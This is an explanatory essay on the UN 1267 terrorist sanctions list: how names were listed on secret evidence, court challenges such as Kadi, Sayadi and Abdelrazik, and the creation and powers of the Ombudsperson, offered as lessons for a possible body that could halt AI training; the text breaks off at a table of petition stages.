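# The UN 1267 Ombudsperson: reviewing sanctions based on secret evidence, and what an AI halt body could copy

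## How the UN terrorist sanctions list worked before 2009

The Office of the Ombudsperson is a United Nations office that reviews requests from people and organisations who want to come off the Security Council's list of alleged associates of Al-Qaida and the Islamic State (ISIL). Every country must freeze the assets of those on the list and bar them from entering or crossing its territory. Governments often propose names based on intelligence that they will not publish or even show to one another, and for the list's first ten years, only the Council's members could decide within the UN whether a name belonged there. Courts and many governments objected, and the Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009. An international body that used evidence it had to keep secret to order a halt to AI training would probably face similar objections, so the office's record is relevant to such a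 body too.

### From the Taliban to a worldwide list

The Security Council has 15 members, five of which are permanent and have a veto. Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, empowers the Council to order measures against threats to international peace. Uppsala University's *The Stockholm Process* explains that the Council generally tries non-military sanctions first, such as arms embargoes or a break in economic relations. Chapter VII decisions bind every member State. Article 103 of the Charter also places a State's duties to the UN above its duties under any other treaty, so it appears that a government cannot use a human rights convention to justify ignoring a Chapter VII decision.

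Sanctions on whole countries severely harmed civilians in Iraq during the 1990s, and the Council turned to "targeted" sanctions against particular people and organisations. The early targets were mostly heads of state and their supporters, who attracted little sympathy. Biersteker and Eckert (2009), in *Addressing Challenges to Targeted Sanctions*, quote a senior UN official who admitted that "the issue of individual human rights was not thought through at the outset."

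The Security Council adopted resolution 1267 in October 1999 to press the Taliban regime, which then ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden for the 1998 bombing of two US embassies in East Africa. The resolution ordered States to freeze Taliban funds, and it set up a committee of the Council's 15 members (the Committee) to run the measures. Resolution 1333, of December 2000, extended the freeze to bin Laden and to anyone the Committee designated as his associate. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, resolution 1390 stopped tying the sanctions to Afghan territory, added a travel ban and removed the time limit.

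After that, the Committee could list a person living anywhere for association with Al-Qaida or the Taliban, and the listing had no expiry date. The 1267 list held 219 people and 73 groups in August 2002, according to VOA's *US Asks UN to Revise Sanctions List of Suspected al-Qaida Supporters* (2002). By October 2009 it held 397 people and 107 entities. The Council moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011. It added ISIL to the original list in 2015, according to the Government of Sweden's guide to the sanctions.

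### How a name went on, and why it rarely came off

A listing began when a government, called the designating State, sent the Committee a name. The Committee later came to expect a "statement of case" with each name, setting out the grounds for listing. The other members then had a fixed period in which to object, and if none did, the name went on the list. A member with doubts could place a "hold" on the proposal, which stopped it for as long as the hold lasted.

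The period was short. It was 48 hours at first, and the Watson Institute's *Strengthening Targeted Sanctions Through Fair and Clear Procedures* (2006), a white paper for the Swiss, German and Swedish governments, describes what that meant in practice. Because of time differences with New York, the relevant ministry at home might already have closed for the day when the proposal arrived. A hold also had a diplomatic price, since it turned the listing into an issue between the objecting country and the designating State. Some members got informal word of a proposal up to three weeks ahead, and others got none. The Committee had lengthened the period to five days by March 2006. (Biersteker and Eckert later credited this change to a resolution of December 2006, but their own white paper had already recorded it.)

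Committee members did sometimes object to proposed listings. The white paper reports that one government submitted 74 names and justified them all in one general paragraph; a member placed a hold, and the Committee listed none of them. Another proposal, for six names, came with 70 pages of faxed material, including arrest warrants. At the end of 2005, 11 proposed listings were on hold.

Once a name was on the list, every State had to freeze the person's funds, refuse them entry and transit, and block arms supplies. The European Commission (2002) defined freezing as preventing any move, transfer, alteration or use of the funds. The rules also forbade others to make funds available to the listed person.

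Few people saw the evidence, partly because the designating State owned it and no rule obliged that State to share it. Governments fear that disclosure will expose their sources, and they do not trust every other government to keep a secret. The Council also regarded a listing as a preventive political measure, so the Committee did not apply criminal standards of proof. Biersteker and Eckert report that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Committee added the United States' proposed names to the list with little or no questioning, even where the case rested on classified intelligence that Washington had not shown to the other members. Countries without a seat on the Council, usually including the listed person's own, did not automatically receive even the statement of case.

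Getting a name removed, or delisted, was harder. Until 2007, only the government of the country where the listed person lived or held citizenship could normally request it. That government first had to negotiate with the designating State, generally without knowing why that State had wanted the person listed. The Committee then had to agree by consensus, which its members read as unanimity, so any member could block the request without giving a reason or facing a deadline. If the members could not agree, the matter could go to the Security Council, where the permanent members had vetoes.

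A single member's objection could stop a name from being added to the list or removed from it. In practice, this made names easier to add than to remove. A member that doubted a proposed listing had a few days to find grounds for objecting, often without seeing the evidence. After that, one member that still favoured the listing could block the name's removal indefinitely.

### The Swedes listed with Al Barakaat

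Al Barakaat was a network of money-transfer offices. A customer paid in cash at one office, and a relative collected the money at another. By September 2001 the network had more than 180 offices in 40 countries. Somalia had no functioning banks, and the UN itself used the network to send money for relief work there.

The 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, a staff investigation of how the US government handled the Al Barakaat network, shows the evidence behind a listing in unusual detail. US agencies had intelligence reports that bin Laden had helped to finance the network and that it passed money to a Somali militant group. Analysts at the US Treasury began work on a designation about two weeks after the attacks and won preliminary approval with a one-page memo. Their outdated retrieval system found only about half of the relevant intelligence. They asked for more time, but their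 managers refused. For each office, they had to show only that it belonged to the network, without evidence against the office itself. They could do this from a commercial business directory or from a list that Norwegian authorities had seized in a raid.

The United States acted against the network on 7 November 2001, and the Committee followed two days later. The names it added included three Swedish citizens of Somali origin, Abdirisak Aden, Abdi Abdulaziz Ali and Yusaf Ahmed Ali, and several organisations in Spånga, a suburb of Stockholm. The notice that the United Nations (2001) published that day lists names and addresses but gives no reasons for including them. The European Union (2001) then copied the names into a regulation that applied directly in Sweden.

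The Committee left it to governments to notify the people it listed, and Sweden, which had no seat on the Security Council, had little information to pass on. Swedish members of the European Parliament protested that the Committee had acted "without a shred" of evidence, as Banks (2002) reported in the newspaper *European Voice*. The rules then had no explicit exemption for food or rent. Sweden later told the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, that the men's families could still draw social assistance and family allowances while their housing benefits were frozen. The Security Council added exemptions for basic expenses in December 2002.

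The Swedish government froze the accounts because the UN required it to, and it could not lawfully pay the money out. *Regaining the Democratic Soul* (Pahlmblad, 2010), a thesis on the case, says the government strongly criticised the sanctions but applied them loyally. In January 2002 the three men asked the UN and the US Treasury to remove them from the list, but neither had a procedure for this. Sweden proposed that the Security Council adopt a criminal standard of evidence for new listings. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, the United States had suggested every name listed up to then, and the Swedish standard could have removed most or all of them. The State Department urged all Council members "in the strongest terms" to oppose the proposal.

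That spring, allied pressure and lawsuits by two money remitters in Minneapolis led the United States to work out a delisting process. Treasury analysts now had to show that each person had taken part in funding terrorism. The Commission's staff found that the analysts had no such evidence, although the analysts complained that the FBI had withheld information from them. The United States then asked the Committee to remove six names, including Aden and Abdi Abdulaziz Ali, and the Committee did so on 26 August 2002. The United Nations' notice, *1267 Committee Approves Deletion of Three Individuals and Three Entities* (2002), contains no explanation beyond a reference to information from two member States. US officials denied that the listing had been a mistake and said that Aden and Ali had sworn that they knew nothing of any terrorist financing and had cut all ties with Al Barakaat.

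Yusaf Ahmed Ali waited four years longer, until the Committee removed him on 24 August 2006. US investigators concluded that he had made false statements to them and in his application for removal. The US took him off its own list the same day because he no longer met the criteria, according to *Unblocking of Specially Designated National Pursuant to Executive Order 13224* (2006), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Two of the organisations, Barakaat International and the Barakaat International Foundation, stayed on the UN list until 22 October 2009.

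Whether the original suspicion had any basis is still disputed. FBI agents went to the United Arab Emirates, where Al Barakaat kept its main accounts, and reviewed some two million pages of records. They found no direct evidence of a link to terrorism. The US Treasury Secretary had announced that the network diverted $25 million a year to terrorist operations, but the agents put its total annual profits at about $700,000. Treasury analysts reject the FBI's conclusion and say that it ignored solid intelligence. However, the Commission's staff learned that intelligence agencies had since dropped the sources for much of the reporting, out of concern that those sources had fabricated it. None of this came from the UN's own procedure, which had no means of testing the intelligence.

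The sanctions also had defenders in Sweden, including the legal scholar Fredrik Stenhammar. He argued that freezing the men's assets broke no international law and that the critics were undermining the legitimacy of UN sanctions, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Legal to freeze assets of UN blacklisted persons in Sweden* (2008). His legal argument could be correct even if the evidence for a listing was poor.

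### Partial repairs, 2006 to 2008

By the end of 2005, a summit of world leaders and an expert panel convened by the UN Secretary-General had pressed for fairer procedures, and more than 50 States had voiced concern. The Council responded in three steps.

Resolution 1730 of December 2006 created a "focal point", an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could send delisting requests themselves. A hostile or indifferent government could no longer keep a request from reaching the UN. The focal point acknowledged the request, forwarded it to the designating State and to the States of citizenship and residence, and later told the petitioner the result. It had no authority to examine the evidence or recommend an outcome, and the Committee did not have to give the petitioner reasons for a refusal. By October 2009, 31 people and entities on the 1267 list had used the focal point.

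Since 2005, the Council had required detailed statements of case setting out the grounds for each listing. Resolution 1735, adopted three days after 1730, set minimum standards for their content, provided for the release of a version without the sensitive parts, and improved how the people concerned were notified. But governments still passed on the notices, and the parts of a statement most likely to decide a case could stay secret.

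In resolution 1822 of June 2008, the Council told the Committee to publish a narrative summary of the reasons for every listing, and to review all 488 names on the list by the end of June 2010. By late September 2009 the Committee had approved only 157 summaries and posted 123. By the end of October it had finished reviewing 50 names and removed eight of them. The Committee removed the two Barakaat organisations as a result of this review. Biersteker and Eckert thought the review had led members to debate cases, where before they had read out instructions from their capitals. But even if members failed to reaffirm a listing, the name stayed on the list unless all of them agreed to remove it.

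By 2009 a listed person could learn some of the accusation and send in a reply, but the governments that had made or accepted the listing were still the ones who read it. Biersteker and Eckert called the lack of an effective remedy for wrongful listings the system's largest failing. Their 2006 white paper had listed an ombudsman as one possible remedy, and in May 2008 a group of States that included Sweden, Switzerland and Germany proposed a panel of three to five independent experts to review delisting requests. The panel would only have advised, and the Council would have kept the final decision.

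### Three separate questions

The list was legitimate, in the sense used here, if courts, governments and those affected accepted its listings as properly decided. People who argue about its legitimacy often treat three separate questions as one.

By October 2009, listed people and entities had brought more than thirty legal challenges around the world. No court had denied the Security Council's authority to list people, but several had found fault with the way governments carried out the listings. The best-known judgment came in September 2008, when the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation implementing the sanctions as it applied to the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi and the Barakaat foundation.

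Complying with the sanctions meant freezing assets and stopping travel, but also proposing names and sharing information. Governments could much more easily neglect the last two without being noticed. Sweden complied fully with a measure it considered unjust, but by 2006 some States had become more reluctant to propose names.

The third question is whether wrongly listed people got off the list. The answers to the other two don't necessarily settle it. Aden and Abdi Abdulaziz Ali came off the list in 2002 without a court ruling in their favour, because the United States had changed its mind. The Barakaat foundation won its case in Europe's highest court in September 2008, but the EU gave it reasons and a chance to respond, then listed it again within three months. The foundation also stayed on the UN list for more than a year after the ruling.

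## Court rulings against the list, 2005 to January 2010

People on the 1267 list could not sue the Security Council, because the UN has immunity in national courts and no international court hears complaints by individuals against the Council. They could instead sue the governments and EU institutions that froze their money or stopped them from travelling. The EU's lower court rejected two leading claims in 2005. But between September 2008 and January 2010, three courts and a UN human rights body ruled against the authorities that had applied the sanctions.

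### Kadi loses in 2005

The Committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a businessman in Jeddah, in October 2001, a few weeks before it listed Al Barakaat. The EU copied his name into a regulation that froze his assets from 20 October, and he sued in December. He argued that the regulation violated his rights to property, to a hearing and to effective review by a court. At the time, only a government could ask the Committee to remove him, so his lawyers also wrote to Saudi Arabia's representative at the UN, but they never received a reply.

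In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, held that in principle it could not test the regulation against fundamental rights, because the regulation only repeated what the Security Council had ordered. Article 103 of the UN Charter places UN duties above even the treaty that founded the European Community, the part of the EU that had adopted the regulation. The Community was not a UN member, but its member States could not escape their Charter duties by transferring powers to it. The EU institutions also had no discretion over the names or the procedure. Any violation of Kadi's rights would therefore lie in the Security Council's own decision, and annulling the regulation would indirectly condemn that decision.

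The judges held that they could check the Council's measures only against peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), the few rules of international law from which no State or UN body may depart. Kadi's claims failed this test. A deprivation of property could breach a peremptory norm only if it was arbitrary, the judges said, and this freeze was a temporary precaution with exemptions for food, rent and medicine. They conceded that any real chance for Kadi to answer the evidence "appears to be definitively excluded" and that no court could examine the facts of his case, but held that neither gap breached a peremptory norm. They also relied on the Council's practice of re-examining the measures every 12 or 18 months, although those reviews covered the sanctions as a whole, not Kadi's listing.

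The court dismissed the Al Barakaat foundation's case on the same day, and both freezes continued. Eckes (2008), in *Judicial Review of European Anti-Terrorism Measures*, criticised the judges for limiting their own jurisdiction to a basic check, and for accepting a use of the EU's sanctions powers that contradicted the treaty's wording. Britain, France and the Netherlands objected that European judges should not review Security Council resolutions at all, even against peremptory norms.

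### The Court of Justice reverses the ruling

Kadi and the foundation appealed to the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in their favour on 3 September 2008. NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reproduces the full judgment.

The Court of Justice treated the Security Council resolution and the EU regulation as separate acts, which the lower court had not done. It agreed that it had no power to review a resolution, and ruled out even the check against peremptory norms that the lower court had allowed. But it could review the regulation, because the EU's own institutions had adopted it and their acts are lawful only if they respect fundamental rights. The UN Charter did not prevent this review, since it leaves each State free to choose how it carries out a resolution. The Court added that even if the Charter had a place in EU law, it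 would rank above ordinary legislation but below the treaty's basic principles, which include fundamental rights.

The European Commission argued that judges should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard. The Court found that the UN's procedure, including the new focal point, was still essentially diplomatic, since petitioners could not argue their case before the Committee, either themselves or through a lawyer.

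The Court accepted that the EU did not have to warn or hear the two appellants before first freezing their assets, since a warning would have let them move their money. It also accepted that security could justify withholding some of the evidence afterwards, but judges then had to find techniques that would protect the sources and still give the person "a sufficient measure of procedural justice". The EU's Council of ministers had given Kadi and the foundation no evidence in almost seven years. It had given the judges none either, because it maintained that no court could examine such material. The Court concluded that it could not carry out its review, and that the EU had breached both the rights of the defence and the right to effective judicial review.

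The Court also upheld Kadi's claim that the freeze violated his right to property. It held that freezing a suspected terrorist financier's assets could be justified in principle, but that the EU had to give him a reasonable opportunity to put his case.

The judgment annulled the regulation only as it applied to Kadi and the foundation, and the Court kept it in force against them for up to three months. Otherwise the two could have moved their assets before the EU adopted a replacement, and the Court said the freezes might still prove justified. The day after the ruling, Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported that the EU had three months to give its reasons or the annulment would become final. The EU sent Kadi its reasons and listed both him and the foundation again. Kadi's second lawsuit led to further rulings in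 2010 and 2013.

### The bind under Article 103

A bank in Stockholm freezes an account because a law in force in Sweden requires it to. The UN resolution binds Sweden directly but the bank only indirectly. A court can therefore strike down the law without ruling on the resolution, and the Court of Justice stressed that its judgment did not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P*, a commentary in the journal *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, stated more bluntly that the EU's core rights prevail over any international obligation, including the UN Charter. Both descriptions are defensible, because a European judge has to annul the freeze, while an international judge would probably still consider the State bound to impose it.

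The government must then either breach the Charter by releasing the money or defy its own courts by keeping it frozen. Under the law of treaties, a State cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Article 103 does not resolve the conflict, because it ranks a State's treaty obligations and does not require a domestic judge to set aside the constitution.

In 2008 the EU tried to satisfy its courts by keeping the freeze but improving the procedure around it. However, it could give listed people only the information it had been able to obtain. To satisfy the courts fully, European governments would have needed either the designating State's cooperation or a better procedure at the UN. This gave them a practical reason to press for UN reform, whatever they thought of the judgment.

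### Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium

Belgium proposed two names for the list and then could not get them removed. Nabil Sayadi and his wife, Patricia Vinck, were the director and secretary of a Belgian charity. Belgium described the charity as the European branch of the Global Relief Foundation, an American charity that the Committee listed in October 2002. Belgian prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation of the couple that September. In November, long before the investigation ended, Belgium gave their names to the Committee, which listed them in January 2003.

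The couple were not allowed to see the information behind the listing. Sayadi lost his job and could not take up another with the Red Crescent in Qatar. In February 2005 a Brussels court ordered Belgium to request their delisting urgently or be fined €250 for each day of delay. Belgium complied within weeks, but other Committee members objected. The Belgian courts dismissed the criminal case that December, and Belgium asked again in April 2006, without success.

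The couple had meanwhile complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It is separate from the sanctions committee, and its findings, called Views, do not bind States as a court's judgment would. Belgium replied that the Security Council had left it no choice and that Article 103 released it from responsibility under the Covenant.

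In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1472/2006* (2008), the majority held that it could examine Belgium's actions even if Belgium was carrying out a resolution. It found that Belgium had violated the couple's freedom of movement and unlawfully attacked their honour and reputation. Belgium had sent in their names before hearing them or waiting for the investigation to finish. Other countries where the charity had offices had not named its staff there. The majority saw no security reason to stop the couple from travelling after the case collapsed. It told Belgium to do all it could to get them off the list and to pay them some form of compensation.

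The couple lost on other points. The majority found no violation of the right to a fair trial, because the sanctions were not a "criminal charge". It also found that they had had an effective remedy in Belgium, since a Belgian court had heard them and Belgium had obeyed its ruling. The Views therefore blame Belgium for starting the process too early, but do not rule that the Committee's own procedure was unlawful.

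The members disagreed sharply over Article 103. Ivan Shearer wrote that the majority had treated the Covenant as equal to the UN Charter, and that Belgium could not reasonably have waited three years for its prosecutors when the danger might be imminent. Ruth Wedgwood thought the complaint was really about the Security Council, over which the Human Rights Committee had no authority. Yuji Iwasawa agreed with the majority's result but thought the majority had avoided the problem. Milanovic (2009), in *The Human Rights Committee's Views in Sayadi v. Belgium*, called the conflict an issue of "truly fundamental importance" and the case a missed opportunity. Shearer, Nigel Rodley and Iulia Motoc were among those who thought the complaint inadmissible, but they still criticized the list, referring to "the extravagant powers the Security Council has arrogated to itself".

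The sanctions committee took the couple off the list in July 2009, nine months after the Views. The Views may have helped, but Belgium had already been requesting their removal for more than four years.

### Abdelrazik v. Canada

Abousfian Abdelrazik fled Sudan, came to Canada in 1990 and became a citizen in 1995. In Montréal he knew Ahmed Ressam, who was later convicted of plotting to bomb Los Angeles airport. Abdelrazik testified for the prosecution at Ressam's trial. In 2003 he went back to Sudan to visit his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice, for about 20 months in all, and he says they tortured him. His Canadian passport expired while he was detained.

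The Committee listed him on 31 July 2006, shortly after the United States had put him on its own list. No one told him which government had proposed his name, though the judge later thought it reasonable to suppose it was the United States. Sudan's justice ministry had cleared him of links to Al-Qaida the year before. In November 2007, Canada's intelligence service and federal police both reported that they had no current, substantial information against him. Canada forwarded his request for delisting, and the Committee refused it in December without giving reasons.

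From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum. Canada had repeatedly promised him an emergency passport if he had a paid ticket home. He got a ticket for a flight on 3 April 2009, but about two hours before departure the foreign minister refused him the passport in a one-sentence letter.

In *Abdelrazik v. Canada (Minister of Foreign Affairs)* (2009), the Federal Court considered whether Canada had violated a citizen's constitutional right to enter the country. Canada blamed the UN travel ban. Justice Russel Zinn rejected this defence because the ban does not oblige a State to keep out its own nationals, and he held that flying over a country does not count as passing through its territory. Letting Abdelrazik return would therefore not have conflicted with the Security Council's ban, and Canada was responsible for its own refusal. Zinn ordered the government to issue the passport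 and kept control of the case until Abdelrazik was home. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Abdelrazik Set to Return to Canada, as Government Retreats from Confrontation* (2009) reported that the government backed down. Abdelrazik returned that month, but he remained on the UN list and his assets were still frozen.

Zinn also condemned the listing procedure, in terms lawyers have often quoted. Because the government that proposes a name can also vote on its removal, he wrote, "The accuser is also the judge." The Committee's guidelines told petitioners to explain why they *no longer* met the criteria for listing, which made little sense for those who said they had never met them. Zinn compared this to having to prove that fairies and goblins do not exist. He also showed that even a powerful government could struggle to get a name removed. The United States wanted to delist a former Taliban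 minister who had changed sides and become a provincial governor working with American troops, but Russia blocked it.

These remarks deserve less weight than the order about the passport, because Zinn did not need them to decide the case and the Committee was not there to answer them. He also mistook the example of the governor for an admission by the Security Council. It actually came from Security Council Report, an independent research organisation. Still, the remarks show how the procedure looked to a judge who had to read its rules closely.

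### HM Treasury v. Ahmed

Britain applied UN financial sanctions through two Orders that ministers made in 2006 under the United Nations Act 1946. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order automatically froze the assets of anyone on the 1267 list. The Terrorism Order carried out a different resolution, under which each State identifies terrorists for itself, and allowed the Treasury to freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion.

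Several men whose assets were frozen challenged the Orders. The new UK Supreme Court chose their appeal as the first it would hear because of its constitutional significance (MacDonald 2010, *Case Comment*). The court had to decide whether the 1946 Act allowed ministers to make Orders that interfered so severely with basic rights. The Al-Qaida Order was especially vulnerable because it left people on the UN list with no access to a court.

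On 27 January 2010, the UK Supreme Court decided *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others*. All seven judges quashed the Terrorism Order. According to Matrix Legal Support Service's *New Judgment* (2010), six of them also quashed the provision of the Al-Qaida Order that applied the UN list, with Lord Brown dissenting. TheCourt.ca's *HMT v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed (UKSC)* explains the court's reasoning that only Parliament, or ministers acting under its oversight, could authorise such serious interference with rights.

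The Security Council had created the Ombudsperson less than six weeks earlier, in resolution 1904, and the post was still vacant. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, welcomed the change but said that listed people still had no effective judicial remedy.

The Treasury asked the judges to suspend the quashing while the government prepared new legislation. On 4 February the UK Supreme Court refused, saying it should not take part in a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Parliament passed an emergency Act on 10 February that temporarily restored the freezes under the Terrorism Order, and a permanent Act followed in December with a right of appeal to a court. People on the 1267 list gained little from their victory, because the EU regulation still froze their assets in Britain.

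The near-unanimous ruling in *Ahmed* is therefore weaker evidence against the UN list than it might seem. The judges held only that ministers could not impose a freeze without a hearing under a general Act from 1946. Parliament remained free to vote for one openly.

### How far the rulings reached

These rulings are good evidence that by January 2010 the list was in legal trouble in the EU, Canada and Britain, where governments could no longer assume that a judge would accept "the Security Council requires it" as a complete answer. The trouble was likely to spread, because judges read each other's decisions and, according to Statewatch (2012), dozens of listed people and groups had gone to the EU courts. Some of them, however, were challenging the EU's own terrorist list.

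The rulings are poor evidence of what most of the world thought. The UN had 192 members, and the courts that ruled against the list were in Europe and North America. Listed people sue where they can find a lawyer and where judges are independent enough to rule against the government, so the absence of a ruling elsewhere could mean acceptance, indifference or that nobody could bring a case. The rulings do not necessarily reflect the views of the judges' own governments either. Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands all supported the EU institutions in Kadi's appeal.

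None of the rulings removed a name from the UN list, and no judge could have ordered the Committee to remove one. Abdelrazik went home because Canada could let him in without breaching the UN sanctions. Kadi won his appeal, but the EU listed him again.

### The argument and the governments' replies

The judges applied different laws, but the central objection to the list can be put as one argument:

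- A severe measure with no fixed end requires a hearing, at least after it has taken effect.
- A hearing is of little use to people who do not know the case against them.
- No independent body had seen the evidence and could correct a mistake on their behalf.
- Therefore, listed people had no adequate protection against a wrongful listing.

The conclusion is about procedure and does not establish that any particular person was innocent. The Court of Justice was careful to leave that question open for Kadi and the foundation.

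Governments answered the demand for a hearing by saying that sanctions are preventive. They argued that a freeze stops money from reaching terrorists and punishes nobody, so the standards of a criminal trial do not apply. Belgium made this argument successfully before the UN Human Rights Committee. It is a good answer to a demand for criminal proof, and it explains why the authorities should not warn a suspect in advance. It is a much weaker reason for denying a proper hearing afterwards, and it becomes weaker still as the years pass. Kadi's freeze had lasted almost four years when the Court of First Instance called it temporary, and nearly seven when the Court of Justice ruled.

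They answered the demand to know the case by saying that disclosure would expose intelligence sources. The Court of Justice accepted this concern, but a reason to keep evidence from a suspect does not automatically justify keeping it from a judge, who can read it in private. The main difficulty was that the evidence usually belonged to another country. An EU institution that had never seen an American intelligence report could not show it to a court in Luxembourg, however good that court's security was. The premise about an independent body therefore mattered a great deal. If someone whom the designating State trusted could examine the material, that might meet part of the objection without giving the evidence to the petitioner.

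The governments' last reply, which disputed none of the premises, was that the UN Charter prevails even if the procedure is unfair. Member States gave the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and agreed to carry out its decisions. In the 2005 case, the EU's lawyers warned that full review by European judges could undermine the UN system as a whole. This concern has some merit, because if every country's courts could suspend the sanctions by their own standards, a suspect's money would be safe wherever those standards were strictest.

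The usual answer is that the Charter also limits the Council. Article 24 requires it to follow the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights, and under Article 25 members agree to carry out its decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Iwasawa relied on both articles in *Sayadi*. Even the European Commission conceded in Kadi's appeal that a resolution in breach of human rights might not be binding, though it denied that EU judges could normally decide the question. None of the rulings against the sanctions authorities settled whether such a resolution is binding. The Court of Justice reviewed only the EU's regulation, Zinn found no conflict with the travel ban, and the UK Supreme Court decided its case on ministers' powers under a British statute.

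## How a request for removal is decided

At the UN World Summit in 2005, governments called on the Security Council to provide fair procedures for adding names to the 1267 list and removing them. The Council created the Ombudsperson in 2009 to hear petitioners, but the Ombudsperson had no say in the outcome until June 2011. Since then, a recommendation to delist ends the sanctions after 60 days unless all 15 Committee members agree to keep them or one member has the matter sent to the Security Council.

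### Why the Council chose an ombudsperson

Ten governments pressed for reform as the Group of Like-minded States: Belgium, Costa Rica, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Some had faced the problem themselves. Sweden had frozen its own citizens' accounts on evidence it had not seen, and Belgium had spent years trying to undo a listing it had proposed.

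The Watson Institute's 2006 white paper had laid out several models for reviewing removal requests. An ombudsman, an expert panel or an enlarged Monitoring Team (the experts who advise the Committee) could review them under the Council's authority. An independent arbitral panel could also consider them, or a court could review the Committee's refusals. The advisory panel that the like-minded States proposed in 2008 was one of the more cautious options, presumably because they expected the permanent members to block anything stronger.

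Thomas Mayr-Harting, the Austrian ambassador who chaired the Committee, called for an update of the sanctions in November 2009, according to UN News' *UN sanctions against Al-Qaida amended with appointment of delisting official* (2009). The next month he told the Council that he had seen some of the procedure's shortcomings, and pointed to the growing number of court cases. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 1904 on 17 December 2009. Its preamble takes note of "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the sanctions.

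The United Nations (2009) summary of the nine-minute meeting includes no statement from a permanent member, so the terms of the resolution are the best available evidence of why those members accepted an ombudsperson rather than a court. A court with the power to annul a listing could have overruled the Security Council on a question of international security. It would also have wanted to see the secret evidence. The Ombudsperson could ask governments for information but could not compel them to provide it, and could not change the result.

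The office was also easy to close, because its mandate lasted 18 months and any permanent member could veto a renewal. The Secretary-General appointed the Ombudsperson "in close consultation with the Committee", although the resolution barred the Ombudsperson from taking instructions from any government. The permanent members gave up very little, and probably hoped judges would object less to the list once an independent person was hearing petitioners.

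### What changed between 2009 and 2011

Under resolution 1904, the Ombudsperson collected information from governments, put questions to the petitioner and wrote a comprehensive report for the Committee. The report could include the main arguments for and against delisting and the Ombudsperson's observations, but not a recommendation. The Committee then decided by its normal procedure, in which a single member could still block a delisting. The Security Council asked objecting members only to "make every effort" to give their reasons.

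Costa Rica's representative, Jorge Urbina, called this a step in the right direction, but he would have preferred an Ombudsperson who could make recommendations. The courts had objected that no independent body could both see the evidence and correct a mistake. In 2009 the Council created one that could, at best, see the evidence. Still, the members now received the petitioner's answers and the governments' information in one document, and they had to discuss it with its author present.

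In resolution 1989, adopted on 17 June 2011, the Council gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend either keeping a name on the list or removing it. A recommendation to remove a name would take effect unless the Committee agreed by consensus to reject it. This rule is called reverse consensus because the members now need unanimity to keep the name, whereas they previously needed it to remove the name.

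Several smaller changes strengthened the review:

- Governments had four months to send information, up from two.
- The Ombudsperson was to meet the petitioner where possible.
- Committee members had to give their reasons when they objected to a request, and the Committee had to give its reasons for a refusal.
- The Council "strongly urged" governments to share confidential information with the Ombudsperson, who had to respect any restrictions they placed on it.

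Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who was the first Ombudsperson, told a press conference that a recommendation to delist now worked as a "trigger". According to the UN's account, she also thought the Council had accepted that it was important for an independent third party to review whether there was enough evidence for a listing.

United Nations' *In Move Designed to Keep Pace with Evolving Security Situation in Afghanistan* (2011) records that Portugal had expected stronger wording on time limits and further changes to the Ombudsperson's role. India worried about the effect on other sanctions regimes and warned against letting political pressure dilute the law against terrorism. In the resolution, the Council also asked governments to steer people who were challenging their listings in court, or considering doing so, towards the Ombudsperson.

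People listed for links to the Taliban lost access to the Ombudsperson that day. They had been able to petition the office under the 2009 rules, but the Council moved them to a separate list and sent their requests back to the focal point, which only forwards them.

### Renewals up to 2024

The Council renewed the mandate in 2012, 2014, 2015, 2017, 2021 and 2024, and kept the recommendation and reverse consensus each time. The terms grew from 18 months each for the first two to 36 months for the latest. The 2017 renewal added 24 months to a mandate that already ran to December 2019, according to the United Nations report of that vote.

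Resolution 2610, the 2021 renewal, also allowed the Ombudsperson to shorten the information-gathering period if the designating States did not object to the delisting. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in February 2022. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) reported asking the three designating States in two pending cases whether they supported the delisting. One said it was opposed, and he had no opportunity to shorten the period.

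Few petitions are likely to qualify for the shorter track. Under resolution 1989, a designating State that no longer supports a listing can ask for the name to be removed. The sanctions then end after 60 days under reverse consensus, without review by the Ombudsperson. If several States proposed the name together, all must agree to the request. A State that has changed its mind has little reason to wait for a petition, so most petitions probably concern people whom a designating State still wants listed or has no firm view about.

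Resolution 2734, of 10 June 2024, is the latest renewal of the Ombudsperson's mandate. Fourteen members voted for it and Russia abstained. *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (United Nations, 2024) shows that the dispute was over sexual violence as a ground for listing, not over the Ombudsperson. But Algeria stressed that member States should drive both listing and delisting.

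Malanjum welcomed two changes in the resolution. Petitioners now receive a redacted copy of the comprehensive report instead of a summary. The Ombudsperson also sends the report, as soon as the Committee has it, to the designating State, the petitioner's own State and any other government that supplied substantive information. Previously, a government without a seat on the Committee could supply information without promptly learning how the Ombudsperson had used it. Malanjum regretted that the Council had left out several of his other proposals.

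The mandate now runs until 17 June 2027, and the Council has said it will review the mandate by 17 May. Malanjum's term ends on 13 February 2027, according to a letter from António Guterres, then Secretary-General. The UN may therefore have to find a new Ombudsperson before the Council decides whether to extend the mandate.

### The stages of a petition

The Council set time limits for each stage in 2009 and revised them in 2011.

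| Stage | Resolution 1904 (2009) | Resolution 1989 (2011) |
|---|---|---|
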